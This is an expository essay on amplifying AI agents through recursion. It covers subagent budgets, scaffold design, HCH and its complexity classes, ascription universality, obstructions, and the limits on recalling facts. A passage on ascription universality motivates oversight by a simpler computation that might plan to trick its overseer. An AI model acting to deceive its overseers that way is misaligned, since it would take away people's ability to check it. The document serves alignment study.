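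Permanent replies also have a drawback, because nobody can improve them later. Ought describes an alternative in which every workspace stays open. A reply might start out as "I don't know", and later instances would improve it a little at a time. After each change, the program would mark as out of date any workspace that relied on the old reply. This lets later instances correct mistakes, but the program has to decide which of many workspaces to work on next.

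### How does a budget limit the tree?

With recursion, an instance could pass its question unchanged to a subagent, which could do the same, and so on forever. Christiano's solution was to give the first agent a budget, such as a billion operations. Viewing something or sending a message uses one operation. The sender also has to transfer part of its remaining budget to the recipient, which can return whatever it doesn't use. An instance that runs out must reply immediately, although it can use the reply to ask for more.

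Suppose the top instance in the multiplication example has 100 operations and sends 40 with each question. Asking the first question uses 1 operation and transfers 40, which leaves 59. If the subagent uses 6 operations and returns the other 34, the top instance has 93. If the second subagent also uses 6 and the third uses 4, the top instance finishes with 81. The whole tree has used 19 operations, 3 on the top instance's questions and 16 on the subagents' work.

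Every operation comes out of the original 100, so the tree can't use more than that, whatever its shape. But the instances may still use the budget poorly, because the sender has to estimate how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it. If it sends too few operations, the subagent may have to stop early, and if it sends too many, the subagent may waste the surplus.

Language models have been bad at judging how much effort a question needs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a leader assigns web searches to subagents. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt. A simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might take more than ten subagents. These rules work something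 like a budget, but the leader can break them.

The scaffold sets firmer limits. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of nesting and twenty subagents running at once, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. The limit of twenty doesn't cap the total number of subagents.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, doesn't let a subagent pass on its whole task. To create another subagent, it has to state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the program refuses the request and tells it to do the work itself. *LCM* compares this to well-founded recursion, in which every step makes the problem smaller and the shrinking must eventually stop. The comparison seems too strong, because the mathematical guarantee depends on a quantity that actually shrinks, while a model only has to write a plausible description of the work it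 is keeping.

### What do scaffolds for language models have to decide?

Most scaffolds for language models are simpler than meta-execution, but their designers still have to decide what each instance sees, who splits the task and who combines the answers. Each decision can go wrong in its own way. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the resulting losses for a long text that a scaffold cuts into pieces. They express the composite's score, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product of three factors:

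ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the fraction of the ideal score that the best available combiner could reach with a perfect answer about each piece. The factor ρ_agg measures how close the actual combiner comes to the best one when both get perfect answers. The factor ρ_model measures how much of the score remains when the answers come from real models, which make mistakes. If each factor were 0.9, the composite would reach about 73% of the ideal score. A better model for the pieces would raise ρ_model but couldn't make up for a low ρ_task.

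In the tensor network project, a subagent can't see the leader's conversation, only the instructions, notes and files the leader provides. If the leader leaves something out, the subagent has to guess or do without it. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that assign work to subagents, therefore require every subagent's prompt to be self-contained. Under the same rules, the leader should return to an existing subagent when it already has the relevant context.

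Showing every subagent everything isn't a good solution either, because irrelevant material can distract a model. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that involve steps such as searching the web and reading files. Subagents received their instructions alone, with the leader's full context, or with context the leader had selected. The success rates at each level of difficulty work out to 42 tasks solved with no context, 42 with full context and 46 with selected context. (The paper's overall averages don't quite match these rates, but they are also highest for selected context.) A difference of four tasks could be chance, though the result makes sense because both extremes have drawbacks.

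Whoever splits the task can leave gaps or assign the same work twice. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave subagents instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that subagents needed a stated objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

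Some tasks are hard to split, however clear the instructions are. Xu and colleagues divided long texts for six kinds of task, using models from 2024. Dividing the text worked about as well as the best single run, or better, on every task except identifying a character from a long dialogue. The clues were spread across the dialogue, so no piece contained enough of them.

The leader's ability matters too. When Ruan and colleagues replaced their leader, Gemini 3 Flash, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B but kept Gemini for the subagents, accuracy on GAIA fell from 80% to 57%. Poor splitting of the task may explain only part of the drop, because the leader also chose what each subagent saw and gave the final answer.

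Combining answers can fail even if every subagent answers its question correctly. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and one piece of the list contains 3, 9 and 12 while the other contains 4, 5 and 20. The right answer is 4. If each subagent reports the second-smallest number in its own piece, the combiner receives 9 and 5, and no method of combining them will give 4. Each subagent has to report its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a planner model rewrite the instructions so that the subagents' answers could be combined. This approach did better than a simple prompt that had each subagent solve its part in isolation.

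The combiner may also have no way to tell a careful answer from a lucky guess. In *LCM*, for example, a subagent returns only its final answer, which saves space but hides the intermediate work. Ought worried that in a large tree, every instance might act reasonably given what it could see, while the overall result was wrong and nobody could notice. It proposed a command that would give an instance a pointer to the record of the whole computation, which subagents could inspect in pieces. But it recognised that checking a large computation this way might be about as hard as solving a complex problem in small pieces to begin with.

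## How powerful is unlimited recursion in theory?

A budget keeps a tree of agents small enough to run. To find out what recursion could achieve at best, theorists drop the budget and assume every agent follows its instructions perfectly.

### From repeated amplification to a single tree

Christiano started from ∅, a policy that always outputs nothing. Let H be a person working for a limited time. An amplification scheme turns a policy A into A⁺, a simple computation that calls H and A, so ∅⁺ is H working alone. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, in which H can consult people who each work alone, and every further round adds a level. Only H does any thinking, so each policy is a tree of calls to H. If every person asks three questions, ∅⁺⁺ takes 4 runs of H, ∅⁺⁺⁺ takes 13, and eleven rounds give the tree of 88,573 instances mentioned earlier. If H is a language model, the whole tree consists of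 calls to one frozen model.

Christiano expected the series to converge, "under some simple ergodicity assumptions", to a policy Ω that further amplification leaves unchanged:

Ω⁺ = Ω

Such a policy is called a fixed point. The assumptions mean roughly that levels far down the tree gradually stop affecting the answer at the top.

An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose H answers a yes-or-no question by asking a copy the same question and giving the opposite answer. Every extra level flips the result, so the series never settles. Now suppose that H answers "yes" outright 10% of the time and consults a copy only in the other 90%. If pₙ is the chance that a tree with n levels answers "yes", then

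pₙ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − pₙ)

This series converges to 1/1.9, or about 53%, and each extra level shrinks the remaining distance by 10%. The answer is now stable, but it does not depend on the question.

Ω has a short description in terms of H, but Christiano noted that it is uncomputable. The halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, shows how that can happen. H could run the program for one step and ask a copy about the rest, answering "no" if the bottom of the tree returns nothing. A tree with n levels then answers "yes" only if the program stops within about n steps. For every program, the answer becomes correct at some depth and stays correct at all greater depths. So the unlimited tree solves the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do. A finite tree can't solve it, because a deeper tree might change a "no" to a "yes".

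### Weak and strong HCH

Ω closely resembles HCH, which Christiano had defined in January 2016. In HCH, a person called Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Developers could only approximate HCH. Each level of a trained version would need its own round of training, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds, as a comment on Christiano's HCH post points out.

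HCH has two versions. In weak HCH, instances exchange ordinary text, and an instance disappears once it has answered. In strong HCH, agents persist and messages can contain pointers to them. Christiano later used "HCH" for the strong version, while many other writers use it for the weak one.

### Which problems can HCH solve?

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the input. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used this to compare ways of overseeing AI systems. These are the results after a correction that Hubinger published soon afterwards:

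| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in a time that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with an amount of memory that grows like a fixed power of n, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time, such as 2 to the power n² | Weak HCH, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
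| R | Solvable by some program that always stops | Strong HCH |

In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, trained assistants help people evaluate the next agent. Each class contains all the classes above it, and mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. All the results are lower bounds, so a scheme may solve more than its row shows.

To say that a scheme reaches a class, Hubinger requires a suitable strategy for the person H for every problem in the class. If H follows the strategy, and the trained model M is the best possible one by the scheme's own measure, M must answer correctly every time. For HCH, the best possible M satisfies

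M(q) = H(q, M)

for every question q. In words, M gives the answer that H would give after consulting M, which is the fixed point again.

Hubinger's first proof put weak HCH in PSPACE. It uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape, following a table of rules. H receives a question containing the whole tape, carries out one step and asks M to continue from there. This method only works if the tape fits into a question.

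In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger, with help from Sam Eisenstat, avoided writing out the tape at all. The instances answer two kinds of question about the machine:

- After i steps, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
- After i steps, what symbol is j cells away from the head?

To find the machine's state after i steps, H asks for the state and symbol after i − 1 steps, along with the symbols on either side of the head, and applies the rule table. H already knows the answers for step 0. To solve the original problem, H calculates a number of steps within which the machine must finish and asks for its state after that many steps.

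The machine may run for exponentially many steps, but the questions stay short because a large number takes few digits to write: 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only 302. Each instance therefore needs to read and write only a modest amount of text.

The tree wastes most of its calls on repeated questions. Each question about the state leads to three questions about the previous step, and those lead to more. Simulating 20 steps takes millions of calls, but the tree contains at most 441 different questions. A scaffold that stored and reused answers would avoid nearly all of this work.

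Strong HCH reaches R by the simpler method of passing the tape along, which works because a pointer can stand in for a tape of any length. The proof covers only machines that always halt. If a machine runs forever, H repeats M's answer for the next step, so "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation and the definition doesn't determine which is correct.

How well this applies to real agents depends on the assumptions. It assumes that H can solve every problem in P, at any length and without mistakes. Sorting is in P, but no person can sort a list too long to read in a lifetime. People can also solve small examples of problems that are thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but they don't account for the fixed limit on how much a person or a language model can take in.

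The assumptions about M are even stronger. Since EXP is larger than P, a model that runs in polynomial time can't give the best possible answer to every question in EXP. One reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded that safety arguments about perfectly trained models wouldn't carry over to anything we could build. Hubinger also pointed out that reaching a class doesn't mean a person could check the answers. If the judge must verify the result directly, debate reaches only NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check.

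### What do written steps and recursion add to a language model?

Similar theorems exist for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can only solve problems in TC⁰, according to results that *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a reasonable number of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote.

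That rules out some tasks that look easy, if a widely believed conjecture is true. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the example of tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, like following five cups through a shuffle. A model that writes down the new order after each move makes one small update at a time, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

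Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when allowed a polynomial number of written steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys such results and explains that with no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. The written tokens record each state and each movement of the machine's head. By adding up the movements, the model can find the head's current position and look back for what the head last wrote there.

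A single model that can write and reread without limit is as powerful as any computer, even without calling copies of itself. But its text keeps growing as it works, so a computation with a billion steps needs a context (the text the model can see at once) of roughly a billion tokens.

Recursion gets around this. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) define a recursive model as a transformer with two extra commands, *call* and *return*. The scaffold keeps a stack of separate texts, or frames, and the model reads only the top one. A call puts a new frame containing only the question on top of the stack. A return deletes the top frame and adds the answer to the one below, where the model resumes.

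*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit of each result kept.

1. The model starts with the whole expression and calls itself on square(double(2)).
2. In the new frame, it calls itself on double(2). The stack now has three frames, and the model sees only "double(2)".
3. It returns 4. The frame below now contains the 4, which the model squares to get 16, and it returns the last digit, 6.
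4. Back in the first frame, it adds 1 and answers 7.

What matters is the length of the longest frame, which Yang, Srebro and Li call local space. The scaffold can store the other frames elsewhere. If frames can have any length up to a fixed power of n, the depth of the stack determines which problems the model can solve:

| Depth of recursion | Problems solvable |
|---|---|
| No recursion | P |
| A fixed number of levels | PSPACE |
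| Unlimited | EXP |

A model that regularly replaces its context with a summary reaches PSPACE, as shallow recursion does, and no other method of managing a single context can do better. Only deep recursion goes further. The proof uses the same technique as Hubinger's, in which each frame holds the input and two numbers that identify a step and a position on the tape.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate scaffold still can't solve problems outside EXP if each frame has the same limit. The scaffold may call tools, use several models or add its own instructions, provided the tools and models aren't themselves more powerful than EXP. A counting argument makes this plausible. With k symbols and frames of length L, there are only about kᴸ possible questions of full length, and a single program could work through all of them in exponential time. The argument doesn't apply to pointers,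 because the data they refer to doesn't count towards the length of a frame.

Deep recursion may need a stack with exponentially many frames, and its running time grows further if the scaffold doesn't store answers for reuse. Recursion alone also can't handle an input too long for one frame, as with the list of a million numbers.

The gain from recursion disappears if context is unlimited. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* proves that a transformer given the complete record of every frame can pick out the active one and behave like the recursive model, with only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The proof does not address whether recursion makes the right behaviour easier to learn during training.

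### Does universality say anything about the agent?

These theorems are less impressive than they may seem, because they require very little skill from the agent. Suppose an agent can only look at two bits and say whether both are 1. Reversing its answer gives a NAND gate, and any digital circuit can be built from NAND gates. With enough copies, suitable wiring and some memory, this agent can run a chess program or a language model. Ought noted that HCH with pointers requires hardly more skill from a person, since each instance carries out one step of a universal Turing machine, looking only at the current cell of the tape.

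The intelligence in such a system comes from the program, which somebody has to supply. Anyone who already has the program can run it on a laptop with far less computation than a tree of agents would need, and universality doesn't help anyone find a program they lack. For example, a program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only a fixed amount of time, so the task is trivial by the standards of complexity theory, but for over 300 years nobody could write that program.

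The same gap appears in Hubinger's definition, which requires that for every problem in the class, *there is* a strategy that H could follow. But a frozen agent already has a policy. Asked whether White can force a win from some chess position, it may search the possible moves through copies of itself, or it may just guess. Proving that some strategy works doesn't establish which of these the agent will do. The theorems about transformers leave a similar gap because they show that suitable weights exist, but training may have produced quite different ones.

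Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, expressed a related worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He couldn't see how a group of many limited agents would together produce a powerful understanding, except by running the code of a general AI that none of them understood.

Despite this objection, the theorems are still useful because they show what would limit an otherwise perfect scheme. For example, weak HCH needs short questions, and a language model that never starts a new frame needs a longer context with each step it writes. But the theorems give no reason to expect a particular agent to become much better when we let it call itself.

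### Being better informed than any simpler computation

Oversight requires more than the ability to run any program. An overseer that runs a suspicious program will get the same output, but may not understand why the program produced it. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* therefore proposes "ascription universality", which requires a composite A to know at least as much as any simpler computation C. If C then planned to trick A, we would expect the plan to fail.

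Knowledge is hard to define, so Christiano worked with beliefs. To find out what A believes, we ask it. C may not answer questions, so we can use any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it based on its behaviour. For example, if C outputs 1 when given 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, we can say that C knows it is prime. If C plays chess, we can assume that it is trying to win and ask what it must believe for its moves to make sense. Different methods may attribute different beliefs to C, and A's beliefs have to be at least as good as those given by any of the methods.

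The obvious way to compare A and C would be to require A to be more accurate about everything. That is too strict, because even a true piece of evidence can mislead. Someone who learns that the street is wet may wrongly conclude that it rained, when in fact a street cleaner had just passed. Christiano instead compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a judge, usually us. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ those of A and E₂ those of C. A's beliefs dominate C's if

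E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs.

For example, let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. The judge learns that A puts the chance of rain at 30% and C puts it at 80%. Under the formula, the judge should also say 30%. If the judge instead said 40% because of C's estimate, the judge would evidently think C had noticed something A missed.

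No fixed system could dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. A therefore gets more resources as C becomes more complex, and in some versions can also inspect C. The composite is ascription universal if it dominates every C when given these resources. Christiano hoped that the composite would need to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown.

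One of his examples shows how demanding this is. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training photographs correctly, and then runs that program on a new photograph. The program may respond to a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. We have good reason to trust the program because it worked on the training set, so the composite has to work out what the curve implies about the photograph rather than dismiss it as meaningless.

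HCH might manage this when the program's reasoning is easy to follow. For example, the program might make deductions from a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can calculate how probable the training data would be if the axioms were true. If the axioms predict the data well, they are credible by Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating beliefs on evidence), and HCH can then follow the program's deductions to reach the same conclusions.

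The problem gets harder if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom. The simulation may determine what Alice is about to do without representing Alice as a person anywhere. HCH would have to search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect arrangements of atoms to facts about people, and test whether they explain the facts it already has.

Those examples assume that HCH has enough computation for Bayesian updating, which in general requires an enormous amount. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that even basic Bayesian inference on a network of moderate size can take exponential time. It expects formal results to need a weaker standard, such as answers that can't be distinguished from the ideal ones. Working out why a program succeeds may also take far more effort than running it, which would undermine the hope that the composite needs to be only slightly more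 powerful than C.

The definition also has gaps. Christiano said its biggest source of informality was the question of which ways of reading beliefs into a computation count as "reasonable". The primality example depends on what C would have output if a prime number hadn't been prime, and he wasn't sure that this could be made precise.

The result also depends on what the judge knows. If the judge knows any fact that the composite doesn't, the composite fails the test, however much else it knows. Christiano thought this might be tolerable for a company assessing its own product, since the company has to rely on its own beliefs anyway. It causes more trouble for schemes that show each person only small pieces of a problem. Some of a person's knowledge may come out only when they look at the whole problem, so by the judge's standards the restricted composite is missing that knowledge.

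Christiano gave no proof that HCH is ascription universal. He expected HCH not to be universal if people in the tree could receive arbitrarily complicated inputs, because some inputs would make them behave badly. Restricting the inputs might prevent that, but the tree as a whole would still have to be able to understand whatever C does, using only the restricted inputs.

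## What can no arrangement of copies achieve?

Theorems about universal computation describe what a tree of perfectly instructed agents could do. Christiano defined two terms, reachability and obstruction, to describe what a scheme can't do.

Both terms apply to a class of policies that we can run efficiently, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. A composite A⁺ is usually too slow to belong to the class, but an efficient agent trained on its answers may come close to A⁺. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C and each policy's amplification is at least as good as the next policy.

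Take an invented class of four policies:

- A adds two numbers.
- B adds up to ten numbers.
- C adds up to a hundred numbers.
- D does the same as C and can also convert the total into yen at today's exchange rate.

Suppose the scheme allows eleven calls. Adding ten numbers takes nine calls to A, so A⁺ is at least as good as B. Adding a hundred numbers takes eleven calls to B, ten for groups of ten numbers and one for the ten subtotals, so B⁺ is at least as good as C. C is therefore reachable from A, although A⁺ can add only twelve numbers. D isn't reachable, because A, B and C don't have the exchange rate and can't get it by adding.

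The chain works even without training B. Replacing each call to B with nine calls to A, the original frozen agent, gives a tree of 99 calls, which is the number of additions it takes to sum a hundred numbers.

An obstruction divides the class into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy from 𝓛 never gives a composite as good as any policy in 𝓗. In the example, 𝓛 contains A, B and C, and 𝓗 contains only D.

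Every policy that is unreachable from A has an obstruction. Let 𝓛 contain A and every policy reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain the rest. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 can't match a policy in 𝓗, because that policy would then be reachable from A and belong in 𝓛. Conversely, if there is an obstruction with A in 𝓛, no policy in 𝓗 is reachable from A, because no link in the chain can cross from 𝓛 into 𝓗. Christiano therefore wanted research to produce both a scheme that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that it can't reach any more.

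One reader, Chris_Leong, objected that a worse policy may amplify better than a good one. For example, an agent that often gives wrong answers might still ask excellent questions. A policy can therefore count as reachable even if nobody knows which weaker policies lead to it. An obstruction is more informative because it rules out every route.

### A function that nobody can work out

Christiano proved that one obstruction exists in a simple model. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits as if by separate coin tosses. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. Let N be the length of the amplification procedure in seconds, and let 𝓛 contain every policy that someone could carry out using only the values of f for strings of up to N bits.

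Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 always produces another policy in 𝓛. The composite consists of calls to the original policy and help from the person. The policy needs only the values for strings of up to N bits. The person can't hear more than N bits before time runs out, so their help also depends only on those values. Someone with a table of the values could imitate the whole procedure, so A⁺ and A⁺⁺ are also in 𝓛. But a string of N + 1 bits had its own coin toss, and the table contains no information about the result.

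Two copies can each take half of a long string if the function has some structure. To find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, for example, two copies can each check one half and a third can combine their replies. With a random function, the values for the two halves have no bearing on the value for the whole. If the limit is ten seconds, the full table has 2,046 entries, and the copies still have only a 50% chance of guessing the value for any of the 2,048 strings of eleven bits. A longer procedure raises the maximum string length but does not remove it. If the procedure lasts a day, the maximum is 86,400 bits.

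How much this matters depends on what f represents. If its values are random bits, other random bits would do equally well. If f encodes what the person values, Christiano thought the problem was tolerable, because an agent could still understand that we want to stay in control and don't want anything terrible to happen, and it could learn the details later. He admitted that until then the agent might have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things, and one reader replied that such mistakes could be catastrophic. Christiano's worst case was an f that encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because agents that knew f might outcompete those that didn't.

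### Facts the model never learned

For a language model, the counterpart of f is a fact that doesn't follow from anything else, such as the birthday of a little-known person. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call a fact arbitrary if every candidate answer is equally likely and the answers to other questions give no clue. They consider any procedure that asks a fixed model a series of questions, choosing each one based on earlier replies, and then works out an answer from the transcript. Voting, hints and trees of subagents all fit this description, as long as no instance can look anything up.

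Let X be the question, Y the correct answer, W the trained model, T the record of all the calls and R the final reply. Then

I(Y; R | X) ≤ I(Y; T | X) ≤ I(Y; W | X)

where each term measures information about the answer beyond what the question reveals. The reply can't contain more of this information than the record, and the record can't contain more than the model. The number of calls doesn't appear, so the limit is the same for a million copies as for one.

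The same rule was only a weak objection to hints because a mathematics problem determines its own answer, but a question about a stranger's birthday does not. If the training data contained nothing about that birthday, the last term is zero and the composite can only guess.

Partial information doesn't help much either. If there are m equally likely answers, Fano's inequality gives

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I(Y; W | X) + log 2) / log m

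Picking out one answer from a million takes about 20 bits of information. If a model has, on average, only five bits of information about the answer to such a question, it will get at least 70% of these questions wrong, no matter how it uses its calls.

Zhao and colleagues also gave 14 reasoning models more time to think about factual questions, without access to outside sources. For most of the models, accuracy didn't consistently improve. With o4-mini it barely changed, even though the model produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Several models gave more wrong answers because they attempted more questions. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case it went from suggesting 2005 as a possible date to being fairly sure of it, after making up supporting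 details.

### Facts the model has learned but can't recall

A model may also fail to produce a fact that is in its weights, and then extra computation can help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to the fact and had it fill in the rest. To test recall, they removed that text and asked four questions, two of them in reverse. A model might know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at that club.

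GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Among models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored, and some of those answers may have been good guesses. Models have probably stored a smaller share of more obscure material, since Wikipedia is a standard source of training data.

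*Thinking to Recall* (2026) also points to hidden knowledge. It reports that reasoning raised coverage on factual questions for every model tested, and that less capable models gained more. This is compatible with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues measured, because they mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking. Some thinking can help a model recall a fact, but additional thinking soon stops helping.

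Asking copies for one fact at a time might recover more. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using nine models and 1,433 questions that each require several facts. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, and the plan was to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. Each model answered every question directly, then in one response with the whole plan in view, and then through separate calls for each step. The researchers checked all the plans by hand, so a bad plan couldn't explain a wrong answer. The checked plans also gave the models help that a frozen agent working alone wouldn't have.

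With separate calls, Qwen2.5-72B gained an average of 12 percentage points across the six question sets. Its accuracy on one of them, Bamboogle, rose from 31.7% to 61.0%. The model evidently had many of the facts but hadn't combined them. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, lost nearly four points on average with separate calls and gained only 0.3 points when given the whole plan.

When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its answer with the plan, both were wrong 67% of the time. The plan corrected a wrong answer in 15% of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18%. One question asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered 159 square kilometres directly. With the plan, it identified the city as Lahore but gave the area as 1,772 square kilometres. The answer key gives 310. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the cases with two wrong answers to missing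 knowledge, though some may be failures of recall like those Calderon and colleagues found.

The disagreements are still useful, because a model tends to repeat its answer when it knows a fact, but may make up a different one each time when it doesn't. Madhwal and colleagues had the composite say "I don't know" whenever the direct answer and the planned answer disagreed. On the Bamboogle question set, this caught 63% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, compared with 37% when they asked the model whether it was sure. On CRAG, another question set, asking the model worked better. Comparing the two answers used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, averaged over all the models and question sets, and it can't catch an error that appears in both.

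Admitting ignorance can improve a policy, but 14% of the answers the method rejected on Bamboogle were correct. The composite therefore isn't better than GPT-5.1 in Christiano's strict sense, even if most users would prefer it.

### What do retrieval and experiment change?

A search tool gives the composite information that isn't in the weights, so the limit set by the weights no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With search, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, its accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and it gave more wrong answers.

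Search can only find what somebody has written down, and other facts require an experiment. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes tests of proteins that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview designed to attach to a target called RBX1, 40% of which worked. Human entrants in an earlier competition had managed 3.7%. A laboratory still had to test Claude's designs to find out which ones worked. A test that either succeeds or fails provides at most one bit of information, however many agents worked on the design.

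This makes experiments a bottleneck for a composite that can think quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where results can be checked relatively quickly, such as mathematics. A proof needs no new facts about the world, and a computer can check it.

### A Go player that stops improving

An agent can also get stuck when it has all the facts. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but a player may never find it. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that plays Go by repeatedly updating its internal state and picks somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Someone might try to amplify it by training a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 updates. The first network would then continue from there, and the second would learn to jump to the new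 result.

Each round saves time, but if the original network stops improving after a while, the rounds only bring it sooner to the state where it would have settled anyway. The process has no outside measure of success, so nothing in it can push the network past that state. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, had such a measure because the rules of Go determine who won each game.

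Settling on an answer isn't a sign of success, because a process can also settle on a wrong one. If you start with any positive number x and keep replacing it with the average of x and 2/x, the result quickly settles at about 1.414, the square root of 2. If you mistakenly type 1.9 instead of 2, the result settles just as quickly at about 1.378. More steps won't reveal the mistake, but squaring the result and comparing it with 2 will.

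Yudkowsky's network was hypothetical, but some language models now work similarly. They run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several ways to keep such models stable over more loops, including training that reduces drift. So extra loops don't reliably help by themselves, and a model whose weights must stay fixed can't use the methods that require training.

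Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do well, but doubted that less capable agents that each last a day could do the same.

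Whether copies help depends mainly on whether the agent can recognise a better answer. A person who knows the rules of Go can have copies play out two candidate moves and see which one wins more often. The Go network can't do this if it can only rank moves. A language model that can write a program to keep score is more like the person. For questions with no agreed way of keeping score, the composite has to rely on the agent's own judgement, and running it for longer will help only if that judgement tends to favour better answers.

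### How capable does the starting agent have to be?

Commenting on *Capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that an efficient way to amplify any weak policy would by itself solve the whole problem of building a capable AI that does what we want. You could start with a neural network with random weights and amplify it repeatedly. Access to a slightly weaker policy therefore doesn't in itself make the problem easier. Shah thought it helps much more to start from a strong policy, such as that of a person thinking for a short time, and to have plenty of time and computation.

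A network with random weights produces noise whatever the prompt, so any sense in the composite's answers would have to come from the scaffold or the person running it. Even in Christiano's series, which starts from the empty policy ∅, the real starting point is the person who does the thinking. For a language model, the starting point is whatever training has put into the weights.

Shah's argument doesn't rule out schemes that work only above some minimum level of ability. That minimum depends on the task. For questions that combine several facts, the agent needs both the facts and a plan for combining them. Qwen2.5-72B's gain on Bamboogle came from plans that others had prepared, but when Madhwal and colleagues checked 120 plans the model had written itself, 103 were valid. They consider weaker models less reliable at writing such plans, so a small model may have the facts and still be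 unable to plan how to combine them.

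## Can a group solve a problem that none of its members understands?

A composite fails on Christiano's random function because nobody can work out its values. People do learn general relativity, but it takes them years. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction for groups of people might be concepts like this, which are slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand alone.

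His example is the task of writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Let H be a person who works for one day and has never encountered calculus, which the theory relies on. The composite can use as many copies of H as it likes. The case that it will fail goes like this:

1. Every copy starts the day without calculus and stops when the day ends.
2. Nothing that a copy could read or hear in one day would make it understand general relativity.
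3. So no copy ever understands general relativity.
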